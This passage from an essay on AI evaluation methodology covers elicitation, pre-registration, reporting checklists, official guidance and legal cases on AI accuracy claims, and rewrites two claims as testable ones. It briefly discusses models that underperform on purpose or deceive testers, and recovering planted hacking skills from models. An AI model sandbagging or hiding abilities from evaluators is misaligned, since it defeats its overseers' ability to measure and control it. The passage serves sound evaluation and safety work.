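METR's precautions are aimed at this. Testers may not use exclusions or repeated runs to lower the score, and an outsider can read the transcripts to check whether each failure was grouped correctly. The testers also declare that they know of no easy way to raise the score dramatically, and ideally a second team then tries to find one. I think this last step is the most valuable because it turns the adequacy assumption into a prediction that someone else has a reason to refute. METR had not shown that failures really divide into these groups, so disagreements about borderline cases are likely.

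The same sorting would be far too generous to a seller. Counting a fixable failure as a success is cautious when testing for a dangerous ability, but it would let the lease seller call all nine omissions fixable and report forty good summaries out of forty. A seller who finds a fixable fault should fix it in the product and test it on new leases.

### Writing the plan down first

Most of these methods leave choices that people can change after seeing the results. Pre-registration prevents this by having testers file a dated plan before they collect any data. The Stanford researchers who tested legal research tools pre-registered their questions.

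*PREP-Eval*, by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, turns the practice into a six-phase procedure. The testers state the purpose of the test and what would count as success, choose and justify their methods, and draw up a plan. They submit the plan to a repository that records the date. They then collect data, analyse it and write a report, which must explain every departure from the plan. For the lease program, the plan would say who writes the prompts, how many leases they use, who marks the summaries and how many omissions the seller can tolerate.

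Testers may still change their minds, as long as readers can see that they did. But a dishonest team could run the test first and register it afterwards. Carro and colleagues suggest that outside reviewers who can demand changes to the plan would discourage this, since a finished test can't be changed. Registration has reduced selective reporting in medicine and psychology, but the case for it in AI still rests mostly on analogy with those fields. *PREP-Eval* illustrates the procedure by applying it to five existing studies and one imaginary one.

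Reports also have to describe what the testers did. Gringras and Salahshoor propose a 13-item checklist, VERSIO-AI, and use simple arithmetic to illustrate why so many settings matter. If a test falls slightly short on nine settings, and each shortfall preserves 95% of the model's performance, 63% remains. At 90% each, 39% remains. Real settings interact, so the true loss could be larger or smaller, but a reader who knows only the model's name can't estimate it. The checklist lets critics make a more specific objection than that the prompt was poor, though it can't make a test good.

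### What official documents ask for

Governments have begun to recommend some of these practices. For example, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are nine countries and the European Union, does so in *Best Practice*, its guide for independent testers.

The document says testers should keep the data they use to improve prompts separate from the data they use for reported results, and calls failing to do so one of the most common and serious mistakes in elicitation. As a starting point, it suggests a handful of items for exploring, 70–80% for tuning and 20–30% for the final result. It also says testers should record each change to a prompt, the reason for it and its effect. It describes pre-registration as best practice, including drafting the report before testers get access to the model.

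Splitting the tasks makes the final result less precise when there are few of them. Of fifty practice break-ins, only ten to fifteen would remain for the final result. Fifteen failures out of fifteen are compatible with a true success rate of up to 18%, compared with about 6% for fifty out of fifty. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science accepts that the split percentages are a rule of thumb and that the absolute numbers matter more. Its guidance covers automatically marked tests, leaves most problems specific to agents to other documents, and does not cover how to interpret results. It therefore helps testers make the adequacy assumption more believable but does not establish when they may rely on it.

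The network's document builds on AI 800-2, a guide from the American standards agency NIST, which calls elicitation "performance optimization". Both documents are voluntary, and in both, how hard testers should try depends on what they want to know. A test of ordinary use should resemble ordinary use, while a test of a model's best performance needs prompts that suit the model.

Developers can sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the AI Act. The code asks signatories to use state-of-the-art elicitation, to reduce the risk that a model underperforms or deceives the testers, and at least to match the elicitation that realistic attackers could manage. Matching attackers is the most testable of these duties, because someone can compare the testers' skills, tools and budgets with those of attackers. Outsiders can do that only if the developer discloses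 what its testers had.

The US Federal Trade Commission has long required companies to have a reasonable basis for an objective claim when they make it. If an advertisement mentions a particular level of proof, the company must have that proof. In 2025 the commission accused Workado of advertising an AI-text detector as 98% accurate when it scored 53% on general writing. According to the commission, developers had trained the detector only on academic text, so the advertised figure did not hold for the users reading the advertisement.

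Texas dealt with a similar claim in September 2024. Pieces Technologies sold hospitals a program that summarises patients' records, and advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000. To support a rate that low by sampling, the company would need about 300,000 summaries without a severe error. The state's attorney general alleged that the advertised rate was probably inaccurate. Pieces denied wrongdoing but agreed in a settlement that, if it advertises such measures, it will explain what they mean and how it calculated them. Those explanations would give a hospital enough information to check the claim, although the settlement imposed no fine and set no required accuracy.

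### Two claims rewritten

The lease seller's original claim was that the program summarises leases reliably. A testable version could read:

> When office staff ask for a summary in their own words, the current version of the program includes the early-termination clause in at least 95% of summaries of leases that contain one.

To test the claim, an outsider randomly selects 300 of the requests that customers send next month, taking no more than one from each customer. The program runs once on each request. Two people who do not work for the seller grade the summaries, counting a refusal as an omission.

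If 22 or more summaries omit the clause, the claim is refuted, because a program that barely kept the promise would have less than a 5% chance of doing that badly. Fewer than 22 omissions don't prove the claim, so a cautious customer should accept it only if eight or fewer summaries omit the clause. A program that omitted the clause 5% of the time would have only about a 3% chance of passing that test, while one that omitted it 2% of the time would have about an 85% chance. If there are between nine and 21 omissions, it makes sense to draw a larger sample. The seller can't blame the customers' prompts for a bad result, because the claim is about how the program performs on those prompts.

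The safety group's original claim was that the model has no dangerous hacking skill. It could instead write:

> This version of the model, with its safeguards off, cannot complete practice break-ins of the kind described in our plan when given our published scaffold, four attempts at each task, 50 million tokens per attempt and further training on sixteen correct examples.

The sample is 100 break-in tasks that the group has not used for tuning, and a single genuine break-in refutes the claim. The plan has to define "genuine" beforehand so that reviewers can exclude a run in which the model found the answer in the test files. If the model fails all 100 tasks, its true success rate on tasks of this kind, under these conditions, is below 3% at 95% confidence.

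Two further conditions address the objection that the team failed to draw out the model's full ability. The same team, using the same methods, must recover a planted hacking skill from all fourteen of fourteen models. The number of steps the model completes must also have stopped rising over the last two doublings of the budget. If either condition fails, the team must report the test as inconclusive, even if the model completed no steps.

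This would be expensive. The final test alone could use 20 billion tokens, and the study would need fourteen convincing planted models, more than Taylor and colleagues made for their two games combined. A group with less money can use fewer tokens and planted models and make more limited claims.

A critic could still say that an attacker with more resources would succeed, that the practice tasks leave out some kind of attack, or that natural skills are harder to find than planted ones. Researchers could change the next test to address each of these objections.
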